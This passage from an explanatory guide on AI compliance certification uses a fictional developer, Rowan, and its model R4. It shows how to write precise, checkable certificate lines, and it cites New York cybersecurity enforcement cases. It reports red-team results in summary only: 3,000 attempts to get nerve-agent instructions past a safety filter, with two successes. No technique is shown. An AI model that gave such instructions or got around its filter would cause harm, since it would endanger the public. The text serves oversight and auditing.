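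3. Fix the date or period. A claim that something exists needs a date: "on 30 November 2026 Rowan held an ISO certificate". A claim about conduct needs a period: "every report due between 1 June and 30 November 2026".

4. State what the signers know and how they found out. "To the best of my knowledge" is worth little alone, because an officer who has looked at nothing can honestly know of no problems. The signers should list what they read and whom they questioned. Linklaters suggests that preparing the New York certification should take "days of work, not hours".

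5. List known departures. The New York acknowledgement is a good model: which requirement, what happened, and what the company has done about it. Rowan has only one departure, so it can list it and avoid the word "materially". A company with hundreds of trivial lapses would need a cut-off, and should state it.

6. Attach or identify the evidence. Rowan can attach a summary of its tests. It should not attach the prompts that got dangerous answers, or details that would help an intruder, but it can give each confidential document's title, date and version so that a regulator can ask for exactly that one. It should also state how long it will keep them.

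7. Require correction when facts change. Healthplex, a licensed insurance agent, had multi-factor authentication on its old email system. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS fines licensee $2 million for lack of email retention policy* (2025) explains that when the company moved to a new system in 2021, it did not check that the control fully worked for people who logged in through a web browser, and an attacker got in that way. Healthplex had certified compliance every year from 2018 to 2021. Events outside the company can matter too. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator gave the launch of powerful new AI models as an example of a development that can require banks and insurers to update their risk assessments.

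### The finished certificate

After these steps, Rowan's one sentence has grown into nine numbered lines and a promise:

> **Certificate for R4, 1 June to 30 November 2026**
>
> 1. On 30 November 2026 Rowan held a certificate, from an accredited certifier, that its management system for developing R4 and providing it to businesses conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023.
> 2. In April 2026 outside testers used the method in Annex A to make 3,000 attempts to get R4 to give instructions for making a nerve agent. The filter described in Annex B was running. Two attempts succeeded.
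> 3. The same version of the filter ran for every user of R4 throughout the period.
> 4. Rowan sent the EU's AI Office every initial incident report about R4 that fell due in the period under Commitment 9 of the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (10 July 2025). Every report was on time except the one in line 5.
> 5. Rowan became aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving R4 on 3 August and reported it on 10 August, two days after the deadline. Since 1 September a member of the security team has been on duty every weekend to send such reports.
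> 6. On 30 November 2026 the editions named in lines 1 and 4 were the latest.
> 7. Before signing, each of us read the scope statement of the ISO certificate, the full test report, the filter's operating log and the incident log, and questioned the heads of testing and security. Neither of us knows of any fact that makes lines 1 to 6 untrue.
> 8. Annex C identifies the evidence for each line by title, date and version. Rowan held all of it on the day we signed.
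> 9. This certificate does not cover R5, which Rowan's staff have used since September.
>
> Rowan undertakes to keep the evidence for five years. Until 30 November 2027, it also undertakes to send a correction within five business days of learning that any line was untrue, or that the ISO certificate or the filter is no longer in place.
>
> Signed on 4 December 2026 by the chief executive and the head of safety.

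Records can show whether each numbered line is true. The undertaking is separate because it is a promise. Rowan can keep or break it later, but it is neither true nor false on the day of signing.

Line 2 gives the number of successes and no verdict. The chief executive might prefer to write that R4 "fails less than once in a thousand attempts", since two in 3,000 is a lower rate than that. But the true rate could be higher, as it could for Alder's model in the earlier example. If it were two in a thousand, and the attempts were independent, the testers would expect six successes, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about

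e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 0.06.

The count is true whatever the real rate is.

Lines 2 and 3 also have to refer to the same filter, or Rowan could have tested R4 with an expensive filter and given customers a cheaper one.

The last sentence of line 7 resembles the "negative assurance" that the SEC does not accept from company managers. Line 7 would be a poor certificate on its own, but the sentence is acceptable here because lines 1 to 6 make positive claims and the signers have listed the checks they made.

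### How one changed fact makes a line false

The numbering lets a reader see exactly what goes wrong when a fact turns out differently. Each row of the table changes only one fact.

| Changed fact | What becomes false | What happens to the related lines |
|---|---|---|
| The scope statement on the ISO certificate covers only R3, Rowan's previous model | Line 1, and probably line 7 | Lines 2 to 5 remain true because they do not depend on the ISO certificate |
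| ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 on 16 November | Line 6 | Line 1 remains true because it names the 2023 edition |
| A software update stopped the filter for some users of the chat app from 12 to 14 October | Line 3 | Line 2 remains true because it describes a test in April |
| Staff hid a second late incident report from both signers | Line 4 | Line 7 remains true if the signers made the checks they listed |
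| The certifier suspends the ISO certificate on 15 January 2027 | Nothing | Line 1 remains true for 30 November, but Rowan must send a correction |

In the first row, line 1 is wrong and the signers' honesty is in question. They signed that they had read the scope statement, which doesn't mention R4. Either they hadn't read it or they knew that line 1 was wrong, unless they misread it, which is unlikely because it is one sentence of a dozen words. In the fourth row, the company's statement is false, but the signers did not lie.

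The third row shows that strict wording makes it easier for a careful officer to sign something false by accident. If line 3 had claimed only that the filter "materially" operated throughout the period, Rowan could argue that a two-day accident affecting some users did not count, and under New York's guidance it might be right. But the strict version is more useful to readers, because two days may be long enough for someone to get the instructions. The best solution is for the officer to search the logs for gaps before signing and list any in the certificate, as line 5 does for the late report.

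None of the five changes would clearly have made "our AI is safe and complies with recognised standards" false.

### What an outside checker should ask for

A checker should not accept the certificate as proof of its own contents. New York's regulator takes this view of its own form. It says that a financial firm that buys services from another cannot rely solely on the supplier's certification when assessing the supplier's security. A business that buys access to R4 should be equally cautious about Rowan's certificate.

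It is usually better to trace a few lines back to the original records than to read summaries of everything. For Rowan, a checker should ask for:

- the ISO certificate with its scope statement, and confirmation from the certifier that it was in force;
- the transcripts of all 3,000 attempts, not only the two that succeeded, to see whether the testers tried varied methods and whether anyone reclassified a success as a failure;
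- the filter's settings in April and on several later dates that the checker chooses;
- the full incident log, including incidents that staff decided not to report and their reasons;
- messages from around 3 August that show when staff first knew about the breach;
- the signers' notes of their questions and the answers.

The checker should also compare the certificate with the previous one. If last year's had a line about tests for cyberattacks and this year's does not, Rowan may have stopped testing, or the results may have got worse.

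Sometimes dates alone can raise a doubt. In November 2026 New York fined the mortgage company Mr. Cooper $4.75 million. The company had not completed a comprehensive risk assessment for almost four years, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026). Its new owner, Rocket Mortgage, paid $2 million over failures that included seven late incident reports, some more than a year late. A checker with a list of assessments and a log of incidents could have found both problems without technical knowledge.

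Other problems show up only in a document's contents. Order Express, a small money transmitter, had a risk assessment when ransomware encrypted half its servers in 2022. But the regulator found that it did not consider threats specific to the company or whether existing controls were adequate, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026). The company's policy on installing security updates covered only a few of the outside products it used. A statement that Order Express "had a risk assessment and an update policy" would have been true but almost worthless. Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* describes the risk assessment as a bridge between hypothetical risks and a firm's actual controls. A checker can test that connection at Rowan by picking one risk, such as the nerve agent, and asking which control deals with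 it, who tested the control and what they found.

Certain omissions in a certificate should make a checker suspicious:

| What is missing | What it may conceal |
|---|---|
| The edition of the standard | The company assessed itself against an old text, or never decided which one it was using |
| Any model or product that the certificate excludes | The riskiest work is outside the scope |
| Any departure, year after year | Nobody is looking for departures, or staff are afraid to report them |
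| The version of the model that the testers used | The company tested one version and released another |
| What the signers read or asked | They signed what someone put in front of them |
| A signature from the person in charge of safety | That person refused |

Each can have an innocent explanation. A small company with a single model may really have had no departures from the standard, and its head of safety may have been on leave. The checker should ask the company before drawing a conclusion. If the explanation is innocent, the company can usually give it in an afternoon.

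Regulators should also check some certificates at random. The New York cases over false certifications in 2021 both involved phishing attacks, so we can learn little from them about false certificates at firms that nobody has attacked. An AI regulator that checked the files only after an incident might not learn that line 3 was false until someone had used R4 to make a nerve agent.
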